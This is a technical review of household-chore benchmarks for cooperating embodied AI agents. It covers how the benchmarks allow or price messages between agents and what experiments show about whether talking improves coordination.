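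Li and colleagues define the success rate in these percentages as the share of an agent's decisions that succeed, whereas Chang and colleagues count completed tasks. The figures fit Chang and colleagues' earlier definition better. The standard deviation reported for o3-mini is 0.4, close to the √(0.77 × 0.23) = 0.42 expected for a yes-or-no result with an average of 0.77. Each model also ran for a fixed ten hours, so the slower ones finished fewer tasks.

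The most detailed recent results are from *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (October 2026), in which Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues ran four language models on 1,000 validation tasks with perfect skills and perfect object recognition. Their results are therefore comparable with the 73% from 2024, not the 30%. They also removed an advantage of the original set-up, in which the robot received the simulated human's observations as well as its own.

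In one condition, each agent knew only about objects. In another, whenever the two agents were in the same room, each was also told which objects its partner could see and given a short description of what its partner was doing, such as "Picking apple_0".

| Model | Success, objects only | Success, partner's activity added | Unnecessary work, objects only | Unnecessary work, partner's activity added |
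|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 58.8% | 62.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 76.2% | 39.4% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% | 81.2% | 44.3% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% | 83.6% | 38.2% | 28.1% |

The best result, 83.6%, is more than 10 points above the best 2024 result. It probably understates what the strongest models of 2026 could do, since two of the four models tested are Llama models from 2024 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a light version. The differences in success between the two conditions are too small to be reliable, because each figure comes from a single run. The fall in unnecessary work is clearer, especially for the two stronger models, which also finished about a fifth sooner.

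Asking a model to predict its partner's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 7 points. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent sometimes left a subtask undone because it wrongly predicted that its partner would do it. Even when given the position of every object, the two Llama models got the type of their partner's next action wrong more than half the time. The smaller model also still did 94% as much unnecessary work as it did without this information, and the larger model 86%, so better searching alone would not have prevented most of it.

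The robot did more than half of the subtasks in every run but usually finished before the simulated human. Washing and filling, which only the humanoid can do, tend to come after an object has been carried to the right place. A robot that moves objects quickly can therefore score well and still leave its partner to finish the chore alone.

Both *LLawCo* (2026) and *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) add a message channel to PARTNR so that the agents can talk. Szlatincsán and colleagues simulated the human with a copy of the model that controlled the robot, so their results can't show whether the newer models would still slow a real person down.

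## How communication is ruled out or made costly

An agent could use a short message to tell its partner things the partner can't learn by watching, such as that a search found nothing or what the agent will do next. The benchmarks differ in whether they allow such messages and in what the sender gives up to send one.

### Benchmarks without a message channel

In Watch-and-Help, each of Bob's commands consists of a physical action and, where needed, an object, such as "grab" and plate 12. Bob has no command for sending text. *Watch-And-Help* lists direct communication as future work. Zhang and colleagues later counted *Watch-And-Help* and *NOPA* among the platforms that neglect communication.

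The original ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge has only one robot, so there is no other agent to communicate with. In Habitat 3.0, neither the robot nor the humanoid can send a message, so the robot has to infer from the humanoid's movements which object the humanoid will take.

### The helper that reads Alice's plan

Agents without a message channel can still coordinate using information they didn't get by sight. In Watch-and-Help, when the planning-based Bob receives the true goal instead of inferring it, his upper planner also uses Alice's plan.

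Suppose Alice plans to fetch plate 12, then plate 52, then the wine glass. If Bob could only watch her, he would have to wait until she walked towards the first plate, and he still wouldn't know what she would do next. With access to her plan, he can go for the wine glass at the first step. Alice replans at every step, so in C-WAH she might have to send a message after every change of plan to give Bob the same information. Each message would use up one of her steps.

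This Bob did better than every other helper except the two that *Watch-And-Help* calls oracles. Bob knows where everything is in both oracle runs, and Alice also knows in one of them. *Watch-And-Help* attributes the result both to knowing the true goal and to reasoning about Alice's future plan, which lets Bob avoid duplicated work and collisions.

Bob's score here therefore shows what a capable helper can do when he knows the goal and automatically receives an error-free report of his partner's intentions. It does not measure silent coordination. Another run, with the true goal but without the plan, would be needed to separate the effect of knowing the goal from that of knowing the plan. The helpers that infer the goal are a better guide to what Bob can do by watching.

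### A decision model with messages

Zhang and colleagues extend the Dec-POMDP by changing what counts as an action and what counts as an observation:

Aᵢ = Aᵢᵂ ∪ Aᵢᶜ

Oᵢ = Oᵢᵂ × Oᵢᶜ

W stands for the world and C for communication. The first line uses a union, so at each step agent i either takes a world action, such as opening a cabinet, or sends a message. The second line uses a product, so each observation contains the agent's own sensor data and any messages from the team. Sending a message therefore uses up a turn but receiving one doesn't, so Bob can read Alice's message while he carries a plate.

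The team's reward subtracts a penalty for every action, including sending a message. Zhang and colleagues assume noise-free broadcast, so every teammate receives exactly the text that was sent, at any distance. Agents therefore never need to repeat a message or confirm that they received one.

### Message length, price and arrival

In C-WAH, a message can have up to 500 characters and takes one of the 250 steps regardless of its length, so a sender has a reason to put everything into one message.

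TDW-MAT keeps the sensors and physical actions of the transport challenge "with a new communication action added", according to Zhang and colleagues' code guide. Messages are limited to 500 characters per frame. Other actions take several frames, but a message seems to take only one. In the printed log of one episode, Alice sends a message at frame 584 and starts her next action at frame 585. That message was probably the logged proposal for dividing the work, which has fewer than 300 characters.

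Sending a message in TDW-MAT takes almost no time, although Zhang and colleagues describe communication as costly in both benchmarks. A message uses one frame out of 3,000, or about 0.03% of an episode, compared with one step out of 250, or 0.4%, in C-WAH. The walk to the bedroom before the message took up to 188 frames.

They don't specify when a message arrives. In the version of the model that Seo and colleagues use for the same two benchmarks, a message sent at step t appears in the partner's observation at step t + 1.

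### How CoELA decides whether to send

Zhang and colleagues built a language-model agent for these rules, CoELA (Cooperative Embodied Language Agent). It has five parts, for perception, memory, communication, planning and execution. The communication and planning parts use GPT-4 in the main experiments.

At each decision, CoELA turns its latest observation into a list of objects and their positions, then updates its memory, which has three sections. One holds a map, the progress of the task and the last known state of each agent. Another holds recent actions and messages. The third holds procedures for carrying out plans, such as how to pick up an object.

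The communication part then retrieves what it needs from memory, converts it into text and has the language model draft a message. Drafting takes computing time but no simulated step. The planning part lists the agent's available actions, including sending the drafted message, and has the language model choose one. If it chooses a physical action, the execution part works out the movements and the draft goes unused.

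This procedure separates what to say from when to say it, and the planner can evaluate a specific message rather than the general option of communicating. But the planner receives only one draft, so it can't choose better wording or different information.

In a C-WAH example from Zhang and colleagues, Alice has 14 options, one of which is to send Bob a drafted message. It would tell him to put his apple on the kitchen table and check the bedroom while she searches the rest of the kitchen. Bob is already in the kitchen with the apple and has told her that he will check the bedroom. The model has Alice search a cabinet instead of sending the message, which saves her a step.

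The TDW-MAT example is less convincing. Alice has just delivered three objects, and her draft message mentions two iPods in the office that the team still needs. The model chooses to fetch a pen instead of sending it. Bob was last seen in the office, so he may have known about the iPods, but a message that takes one frame would probably have been worth sending anyway. The model's printed reasoning doesn't mention the message. Neither printed planning prompt states how long a message takes, although the TDW-MAT prompt warns that it may be costly to go to another room.

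CoELA's prompts also shape what the agents say. Zhang and colleagues begin the dialogue history with two scripted messages. Alice promises to report any goal objects she finds and any subgoals she finishes, and to ask for help when necessary. Bob then thanks her and promises the same. The prompt also includes a note that messages should be accurate, helpful and brief, without repetition.

The agents therefore start with an agreement about what to report, without having to work it out or spend steps on it. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting communication emergent and observed agents sharing progress and asking for help. In the seed messages, the agents already promise to do both. The seed messages don't determine the details, such as which room Bob offers to search, or when he stays silent because he has just found the last remaining object.

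For their study with people, Zhang and colleagues also gave the older planner a way to talk, using three fixed templates:

| Template | When the planner sends it | What the receiving planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | After putting an object in its place | Drops that subgoal |
| Intent | After changing its subgoal | Avoids choosing the same one |
| Belief | On entering a new room | Updates its guesses about where objects are |

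The belief template also covers cabinets that turned out to be empty. The planner can combine all three templates into one message to save steps, which C-WAH encourages because each message takes a fixed number of steps.

### When a message pays for itself

A message that takes one step to send is worth sending only if it saves the team more than one step. Suppose Bob has searched three bedroom cabinets, found no wine glass and closed them again. If he says nothing, Alice may walk eight steps to the bedroom, open the three cabinets and walk eight steps back, wasting 19 steps. If p is the probability that she would make this trip, Bob's message saves her 19p steps on average, so it is worth sending when 19p > 1, or when p is above about 5%.

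This simple rule treats Alice's steps and Bob's as interchangeable, but C-WAH measures when the whole task is finished, so the result depends on who finishes last. The table assumes that without the message Alice would certainly make the trip and finish her share at step 80. With the message, she finishes at step 61.

| Bob finishes his share without sending | Bob finishes after sending | Team finishes without the message | Team finishes with it | Steps saved |
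|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | Step 51 | Step 80 | Step 61 | 19 |
| Step 70 | Step 71 | Step 80 | Step 71 | 9 |
| Step 90 | Step 91 | Step 90 | Step 91 | −1 |

In the first row Bob has time to spare, so his message doesn't delay the team. In the last row he is the busier agent, so the team finishes one step later even though the message spares Alice a long walk. The message would still be worth sending if she used the time saved to take over some of his work.

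A message saves fewer steps if it arrives late. If Alice sets out just as Bob sends it, she takes one step towards the bedroom before it arrives and one step back, so she saves 17 steps instead of 19. Each further step she takes towards the bedroom before it arrives reduces the saving by another two.

Sending a message is far easier to justify in TDW-MAT. If a message takes one frame and could prevent a walk of 188 frames, it saves time on average whenever the chance of preventing that walk is above roughly 1 in 190. An agent therefore loses very little time by mentioning everything that might be useful.

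Seo and colleagues built a planner that makes this kind of comparison explicitly. It lists possible situations, such as "the cupcake is in the living room" or "Bob knows where the cupcake is", and assigns an action to each. Sending a message is one of the possible actions. The score of an action is

score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost

A language model estimates how likely the situation is and how much the action would advance the goal in that situation. The cost of a movement grows with its distance, and the cost of a message with its length. The constant λ sets the weight of these costs.

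Suppose Alice thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the cupcake is in the living room, and going there would bring a gain of 0.8 at a weighted cost of 0.2. The score is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.12. Asking Bob might have a likelihood of 0.5, a gain of 0.6 and a weighted cost of 0.1, for a higher score of 0.20, so Alice asks. The planner's costs don't quite match the rules of C-WAH, where a message takes one step whether it has 20 characters or 500.

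### Other ways to count the cost

In *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that counting each message as a full step overstates the time communication takes, since sending a short text is much faster than handling an object. They adapted C-WAH and TDW-MAT into HiddenCoop, a benchmark in which some objects need two agents to carry them. An agent learns that an object needs two carriers only by trying to grasp it or by getting a message from a partner that has tried.

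HiddenCoop measures time in standardised seconds, and the time a message takes depends on its length. Its C-WAH version allows 2,500 characters per second, so a 500-character message takes 0.2 seconds. Grasping an object takes 1.6 seconds, and opening a container takes 3.2 seconds, which is 16 times as long as sending the message. In the original C-WAH, opening a container and sending a message each took one step.

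The TDW-MAT version allows 125,000 characters per second, which is 500 per frame because HiddenCoop counts 250 frames as one second. This is the same as the old limit, so the new rate makes a real difference only in C-WAH. In both versions, the maximum message length rises to 12,000 characters.

The sender still gives up a turn, because it can't start a physical action in the same step as it sends a message. A step lasts for the longest of three times: the time taken by physical actions, the time taken by messages, and a minimum that applies if nothing else happens. Suppose Bob sends 500 characters while Alice opens a cabinet. The step lasts 3.2 seconds, the same as if he had sent nothing. But Bob does no physical work during that step, so the time he loses by sending the message depends more on what Alice is doing than on how much he writes.

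*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures communication in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. With GPT-4o on the symbolic version of C-WAH, pairs of CoELA agents generated an average of 993 tokens of communication per episode. Agents using *CaPo*'s method, which relies on several rounds of discussion, generated 11,324. Agents using the paper's own method predict their partner's intentions and send a message only when they predict a conflict or a benefit, and they generated 314.

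These counts suggest that not all of the text used up turns in C-WAH. At about four characters per token, 11,324 tokens are roughly 45,000 characters, enough for 90 messages of maximum length. The *CaPo* teams finished in about 60 steps on average, or 120 turns between two agents. Sending all the text would have left only 30 turns for the housework. Perhaps the agents never sent much of what they generated, or the step count excluded their discussions.

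In *Collaborative Tree Search* (2025), agents used an average of 7,923 characters each time they updated their plan, which would fill 16 messages in C-WAH, yet they finished the tasks in an average of 49 steps. The paper measures each update in characters and seconds instead of steps. If two methods that use this much communication are compared by steps alone, the comparison may leave out most of the text and time that communication took.

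### Asking the way in Habitat 3.0c

A benchmark can also limit communication by location. *Robots Ask the Way* (Sacco, Scofano and colleagues, 2026) introduces Habitat 3.0c, which extends Habitat 3.0 to homes with several simulated people. The robot has to find and follow one particular person. It receives a message about that person when it comes close to someone else and faces them.

The message has five parts: whether the speaker has seen the person, how many steps ago, where, in which direction the person was heading, and the speaker's own recent path. Positions are relative to the speaker, as in "about four metres in front of me". The message omits room names so that the robot learns to use directions instead of associations with places.

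The robot controls only its speed and turning, so it can't compose a question or ask for clarification. It asks for help by approaching someone, which requires a detour, and it gets no help from people it never meets.

In each episode, there is a 25% chance that the people ignore the robot throughout. Sacco and colleagues introduced this setting together with a collision-avoidance system. They explain that it lets people walk into the robot, which then learns to give way. The setting seems to concern how people move, not whether they answer.

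Simply adding the messages to the robot's inputs didn't help, so Sacco and colleagues first trained a separate network on 2.4 million recorded messages to estimate the person's current location. The robot then learned to use this estimate. The table compares this robot with others that had the same or less training. An episode succeeds if the robot finds the right person and follows them at a safe distance for the required time.

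| Robot | Training steps | Finding success | Steps to find the person | Collision rate | Episode success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 200 million | 0.71 | 618 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| No messages | 270 million | 0.72 | 573 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Messages as plain input | 200 million | 0.70 | 608 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Messages as plain input | 270 million | 0.71 | 618 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Messages with the trained network | 270 million | 0.78 | 572 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

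Sacco and colleagues mainly compare against the third row, and episode success rises by 10 points in that comparison, from 0.14 to 0.24. The gain is 8 points against robots that trained for equally long. The apparent gain in speed disappears in this second comparison, because the robot without messages needed almost exactly the same number of steps after longer training.

The higher episode success probably came from more than better information about where the person was. The robot also collided with people less often, and Sacco and colleagues suggest that approaching people for information gives it practice in avoiding them. When they hid the speaker's path from the trained robot, it found the person just as often, but its episode success fell from 0.24 to 0.18. Hiding whether the speaker had seen the person lowered finding success from 0.78 to 0.73.

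Sacco and colleagues also trained a version that receives the message as an English sentence. They tested it in 100 episodes in which people wrote the answers, often leaving out exact distances and times. It reached an episode success of 0.23. The simulation stopped while each person answered, so the robot lost no time while they thought and typed.

The table brings together the message rules of all these benchmarks.

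| Benchmark | Who can send | Longest message | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-and-Help | Nobody | None | None |
| ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge | Nobody, as there is one agent | None | None |
| Habitat 3.0 | Nobody | None | None |
| C-WAH | Both agents, at any distance | 500 characters | One of 250 steps |
| TDW-MAT | Both agents, at any distance | 500 characters per frame | Apparently one of 3,000 frames |
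| HiddenCoop | Both agents, at any distance | 12,000 characters | Time according to length, and no new physical action in that step |
| Habitat 3.0c | People, when the robot is close and facing them | Five fixed facts | The robot's detour |

### Reasons to ban, price or limit talk

Banning communication makes sense when researchers want to measure what an agent can infer from behaviour. If Bob could ask Alice for her goal, he wouldn't need the Watch stage. In social rearrangement, the two agents only have to coordinate who takes which object, and the humanoid could settle that by announcing its choice. But people who share a chore at home can normally talk to each other, so a test without messages covers an unusual situation, and an agent may fail it because it lacks a fact that any partner would have mentioned.

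Free and unlimited messages create the opposite problem, because agents that report everything have nearly pooled their observations and never have to decide what is worth saying. In *MECoBench* (2026), for example, agents decide whether to send a message before they plan a physical action, so the message doesn't replace the action.

When messages use up steps, agents must decide whether each one is worth sending. C-WAH's step count includes these steps, so it reflects both the steps that talking saves and the steps it takes. A silent team can then be compared directly with a talkative one, provided that every message is counted.

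The benchmark requires an agent to stop working to send a message, which Zhang and colleagues justify by pointing out that communication takes time in real life. It does, but people can talk while they carry plates, and a robot can transmit data while it drives, so the rule is a design choice rather than a physical limit.

None of these benchmarks penalizes the receiver of a message, although Seo and colleagues point out that constant questions and reports can disrupt a person's work. Computing time usually isn't counted either, and HiddenCoop explicitly excludes it from its clock. *Collaborative Tree Search* reports 26.8 seconds for each update of the plan, long enough for an agent to open eight cabinets at HiddenCoop's rates.

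## Whether talking improves results

Language-model agents that exchange messages have often beaten older agents that don't communicate, but they also plan differently, so the messages may not explain the better results. Measuring the effect of messages requires running the same agents with and without them. Few researchers have done this, and the two most direct tests, from 2023 and 2026, gave conflicting results.

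### The first results, from 2023

The table compares CoELA, the GPT-4 agent that Zhang and colleagues built, with the two original benchmarks' planners, which use no language model. Lower scores are better in C-WAH, and higher scores are better in TDW-MAT.

| Team | C-WAH, steps | C-WAH from images, steps | TDW-MAT, transport rate | TDW-MAT with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | 111 | 141 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
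| Two planners | 75 | 103 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| One planner and one CoELA | 59 | 94 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Two CoELA agents | 57 | 92 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| One controller with pooled observation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.15 |

Most of CoELA's advantage over planners evidently didn't depend on talking. In C-WAH, replacing one of two planners with a CoELA agent saved 16 steps on the chores, even though the remaining planner apparently took no part in any conversation. Replacing that planner too made conversation possible but saved only two more steps. In TDW-MAT, the first replacement added 8 points and the second added 2. These figures may understate the value of talking, because the second CoELA agent had less waste left to remove.

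The pooled controller delivered less than a third of what one planner delivered alone, although in principle it should do at least as well as two separate agents, since it could follow any plan they follow. It was probably undertrained. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 200,000 frames, or about 67 episodes' worth, whereas Gan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning robot had 10 million frames and still reached only 0.12 in the original challenge. The controller's score is therefore weak evidence about pooled observation. In PARTNR, where one language model controlled both bodies, pooling reduced the number of steps.

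All these averages come from few episodes, ten in C-WAH and 24 in TDW-MAT. Zhang and colleagues ran the planners five times but CoELA only once, because of the cost. Two later papers report different results for a pair of CoELA agents with GPT-4o on C-WAH. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team*, measured 48.4 steps, while *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* gives 60.5. This gap of 12 steps is larger than the improvement of about eight steps over CoELA that each paper reports for its own agent.

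Results also depend on the language model. With Llama 2, two CoELA agents delivered 53% of the targets in TDW-MAT, a smaller share than two planners delivered. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 572 good examples from agents that used GPT-4, the share rose to 70%.

### Switching the messages off

When Zhang and colleagues disabled messages between two CoELA agents in C-WAH, they saw no significant loss of performance. They explain that sending a message takes time, and that current models could not reliably predict a partner's behavior or handle the ambiguity of ordinary language.

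The test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. CoELA with GPT-4o averaged 60.5 steps over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.25 steps between runs. If the GPT-4 results varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 steps. Only a difference of more than about six steps, or a tenth of an episode, would have been distinguishable from chance variation.

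People worked more efficiently with a CoELA agent that talked than with a silent one. Eight people carried out 80 trials in C-WAH, working alone, with CoELA, with a silent CoELA, or with a planner that used fixed message templates. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the talking agent at 6.3 and in the silent one at 4.7 (p = 0.0003). In one trial, the person reported some progress and suggested how to divide the search, CoELA replied with its own plan, and the two never searched the same place.

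The p-value probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the roughly 20 trials in each condition came from only eight people, and ratings from the same person are not independent. The participants could also see whether their partner talked, so some of their trust may reflect how they think an agent should behave rather than how much it helped.

Seo and colleagues later asked 12 people to compare three versions of their agent PCE, a planner that weighs sending a message against taking physical actions. One version sent a message when it judged that worthwhile, one never sent messages, and one had to send a message before every physical action. The selective version scored highest for appropriateness, usefulness, efficiency and trust. In interviews, participants complained that constant messages interrupted their work and that the silent agent's intentions were unclear.

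### Later agents with fewer messages

Several research groups have since tried to improve on CoELA by making agents more selective about when they send messages. CoBel-World, the agent in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, keeps a list of beliefs in a fixed format. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are working together. If Alice sees Bob with a banana, she records that he is holding it. If Bob writes that he has found an apple in the bedroom, she records that Bob believes the apple is there. A language model uses these beliefs to predict Bob's plans, and Alice writes to him only if their plans conflict or one of them lacks a fact that the other has.

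The table gives the share of targets that pairs of agents delivered in TDW-MAT, followed by the number of communication tokens they generated per episode. CaPo is the older agent that plans through several rounds of discussion.

| Agent | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA | 77% (3,735 tokens) | 63% (3,000) | 81% (2,512) |
| CaPo | 65% (7,711) | 57% (7,052) | 79% (4,433) |
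| CoBel-World | 85% (1,475) | 80% (641) | 85% (901) |

Agents using CoBel-World talked the least and delivered the most objects with every model. In C-WAH with GPT-4o, they finished in 52 steps, compared with about 60 for the other two. The lead was larger when the agents had to work from images, at 71 steps against 99.

Two planners without a language model delivered 76% of the target objects in the same TDW-MAT tests, more than CaPo did with Qwen3-32B and more than either CaPo or CoELA did with DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper attributes such results to small language models, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is a large one. Agents that can converse may therefore still cooperate less well than programs that can't.

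Selective agents also misread messages. In one case, Alice wrote that she would continue exploring the office and take objects to the bed. Bob's model combined the two parts of the sentence and recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office.

Seo and colleagues counted messages instead of tokens. They ran PCE and four other agents on both benchmarks under the same rules. The table shows their results with GPT-4o mini. REVECA, an earlier agent from the same research group, asks its partner for information to check a plan. CoTS, the agent from *Collaborative Tree Search*, discusses and compares several joint plans.

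| Agent | C-WAH, steps | C-WAH, messages | TDW-MAT, delivered | TDW-MAT, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 42.8 | 1.7 | 87.5% | 3.6 |
| REVECA | 46.8 | 6.0 | 81.3% | 43.8 |
| CoELA | 60.4 | 9.9 | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| CaPo | 60.8 | 8.7 | 73.3% | 70.8 |
| CoTS | 64.0 | 10.2 | 75.0% | 108.9 |

PCE also performed best with the two other models in the study, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 4B. With Gemma 3 4B, the smallest, it needed 59 steps in C-WAH and delivered 71% of the targets in TDW-MAT.

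LIET, the agent in *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team*, tries to write better messages. After receiving a message, an agent considers whether it was useful and updates a shared list of tips, such as assigning tasks clearly. The list has at most 100 words and guides both agents' later messages. LIET also has a small language model that Li and colleagues trained to predict how many steps each action will take.

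With GPT-4o, LIET finished C-WAH in 40.3 steps, compared with 48.4 for CoELA. In TDW-MAT, LIET delivered 79.6% of the targets and CoELA delivered 74.2%. With Llama 3.1 70B, LIET's lead was similar in C-WAH (50.4 steps compared with 58.8) but only 3 percentage points in TDW-MAT.

Some of LIET's advantage may come from outside the message channel. An agent that updates the tips also receives its partner's current plans, which the paper labels privileged information. For training data, Li and colleagues collected ten exploratory episodes for C-WAH but don't specify where they came from. *LLawCo* points out that C-WAH has no training set, so the exploratory episodes may overlap with the ten test episodes, in which case LIET was trained in the same homes it was tested in.

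### More talk, less talk or better planning

In CoBel-World and PCE, agents that talked less did better. In C-WAH, sending fewer messages must explain part of this, since every message takes a step. In Seo and colleagues' figures, CoELA sent about eight more messages than PCE and needed almost 18 more steps. Even if a single agent had sent all the extra messages, they would account for fewer than half of the extra steps. The rest must come from what the agents did between messages.

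Sending messages takes hardly any time in TDW-MAT, so it can't explain the differences in results there. CoTS sent 109 messages per episode, which would take up less than 4% of the 3,000 frames even if they all came from one agent. It also delivered more targets than CoELA, which sent far fewer messages. With GPT-OSS 20B, CoELA sent slightly fewer messages than PCE (11.6 against 13.8) but delivered 55% of the targets, while PCE delivered 81%.

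Whether CoELA or CaPo performs better also depends on the study. CaPo delivered less than CoELA with all three models in the CoBel-World experiments, but more with all three in those by Seo and colleagues. CaPo's agents talked more in both studies, so the amount of talk is a poor guide to performance.

Tests that remove one component suggest that a nearly silent agent can match a talkative one if it plans well. Without the component that arranges its assumptions into a decision tree, PCE sent only 0.26 messages per C-WAH episode. It needed 46.8 steps, four more than the full version but the same as REVECA, which sent six messages. The removed component also affects how PCE chooses physical actions, so the four extra steps don't measure the value of its messages.

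PCE's better plans took more computation in TDW-MAT. With GPT-4o mini, it used about 198,000 tokens per episode for reasoning and messages combined, 75% more than CoELA. It reasoned more than CoELA but communicated less. In C-WAH, where its episodes were much shorter, PCE used fewer tokens than CoELA.

Predicting the partner matters most for CoBel-World. Removing its procedure for updating beliefs and predicting plans raised the number of steps in C-WAH from 52 to 68, about the same as for two silent planners. Keeping the procedure but storing beliefs as ordinary text raised it to 55. The predictions help CoBel-World avoid conflicts without sending messages and decide when to send one, but the paper does not separate these effects.

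A CoBel-World agent can also improve results when its partner is a different kind of agent. In TDW-MAT, two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the target objects, a mixed pair delivered 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%. Replacing one agent therefore produced more than half of the gain, as it did in CoELA's own results with a planner.

The LIET results are harder to interpret. With both evolving tips and learned estimates of action costs, the agents needed 40.3 steps. They needed 49.3 when Li and colleagues replaced the tips with a fixed template, and 52.7 without the cost estimates. CoELA, which has neither feature, took 48.4 steps in the same study, so LIET beat it only with both features. Perhaps better messages help only an agent that can judge costs. With ten episodes, chance may also explain part of the pattern.

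*LLawCo* looks for the causes of poor cooperation in the agents' failed episodes. In one, an agent kept asking its partner to put objects on the table and never picked any up itself. A language model summarises such failures as up to five general rules, or "laws", such as "Talk when necessary" and "Wait for partner". It then selects successful episodes that follow the rules, writes a justification for each action and trains on the result. The method does not need a stronger model to learn from.

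C-WAH and TDW-MAT have too few episodes for this kind of training, so the paper introduces PARTNR-Dialog. This version of PARTNR adds a "Talk" action and has 2,000 training episodes and 1,000 validation episodes. Across four language models, the method raised the success rate by an average of 4.5% on PARTNR-Dialog and 6.8% on TDW-MAT, compared with the strongest earlier agent that could talk. The rules cover waiting and keeping track of objects as well as talking, so the gains can't be credited to communication alone.

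### MECoBench and free messages

*MECoBench*, published in June 2026, offers the clearest comparison of agents with and without messages. It has 96 household chores in VirtualHome, the simulator that Watch-and-Help also uses. Five of its eight kinds of chore come from Watch-and-Help, and the new ones include laying out toiletries and setting up a desk. Each chore has two to seven subgoals.

Every chore comes in two versions, which makes 192 test cases. In the parallel version, the agents can enter every room, so each could do any part of the work. In the sequential version, each agent has its own rooms and can't leave them. If the toothpaste is in Alice's part of the home and belongs on a counter in Bob's, she has to carry it to a door and hand it to him, which works only if they are within two metres of each other. The agents therefore depend on each other in the sequential tasks, unlike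 in C-WAH.

The agents are multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. At each step, an agent receives four images, taken facing front, back, left and right. By default it also receives a description of each target object and a list of where to find it, so the agents have little searching to do.

Sending a message does not use up a step. In the standard set-up, called broadcast, each agent may send one message to all the others before everyone acts. In the discussion set-up, agents take turns sending messages and can continue for further rounds until they agree. In a third, one agent leads, collecting reports and giving each agent an instruction. A silent set-up allows no communication.

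The benchmark also removes most of the advantage of extra labour. In the parallel tasks, each team has 60 steps to divide among its agents, so one agent gets all 60, two get 30 each, and five get 12 each. A second agent therefore adds no steps, although a pair can carry four objects at once instead of two.

The table shows the success rates of the four models that *MECoBench* tested with and without messages. All the talking pairs used broadcast.

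| Model | Parallel, one agent | Parallel, silent pair | Parallel, talking pair | Sequential, silent pair | Sequential, talking pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 71.9% | 83.3% | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.4% | 86.5% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 58.3% | 58.3% | 80.2% | 7.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 35.4% | 27.1% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

In the parallel tasks, splitting the steps between two silent agents barely improved results and sometimes made them worse. When the pairs could talk, three of the four models beat a single agent by 8 to 22 points, while the fourth, Gemma 4, only returned to its single-agent level.

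Without messages, the pairs scored about 15 points lower on average in the parallel tasks and 38 points lower in the sequential ones. With 96 chores per condition, the drops for the two Qwen3-VL models in the parallel tasks are too large to be due to chance. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 also scored lower in those tasks, but their drops are less certain. Qwen3-VL 8B dropped only 3 points in the sequential tasks because it rarely succeeded even with messages.

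When the agents had separate rooms, not being able to send messages hurt results so much because each agent had to guess which door to go to for a handover, and when. Without messages, the share of handovers that failed rose from 40% to 90% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 29% to 73% for Qwen3-VL 32B. Pairs using Qwen3-VL 8B never attempted a handover without messages.

Messages also affected how large a team could usefully become. The next table gives success rates for Qwen3-VL 32B in the parallel tasks.

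| Agents | With messages | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 46.9% |
| 5 | 74.0% | Not tested |

*MECoBench* concludes that messages matter more as the team grows. This is true of Qwen3-VL 32B, where the gap between teams with and without messages widens from 22 points with two agents to 38 with four. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the gap narrows from 19 points to 15. Even with messages, agents in larger teams got in each other's way. In teams of five, Qwen3-VL 32B agents often reached for the same object, with a duplicate-grab rate of 57.4%.

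The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from the first half of 2026. When two agents could exchange messages, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 89.6% of the parallel tasks and 77.1% of the sequential ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77.1% and 57.3%. In the parallel tasks, adding a second agent raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 4 points and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 3. *MECoBench* reports no runs without messages for either model, so the evidence that messages help comes only from Gemma 4 and the Qwen models.

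A model that performs well alone may not perform well in a pair. InternVL 3.5 241B succeeded in 83.3% of the parallel tasks alone, the same rate as Gemma 4 31B. When it worked as a pair that could talk, it succeeded in 71.9% of the parallel tasks and only 3.1% of the sequential ones.

### Leaders and shared records

In teams of two, most models did best with a leader, but the differences were small. In the sequential tasks, Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 85.4% of cases with a leader, 82.3% with broadcast and 81.2% with discussion. GPT-5.4 scored about 77% with all three. As teams grew, having a leader stopped helping sooner than broadcast did, because one agent had to process every report and give every instruction.

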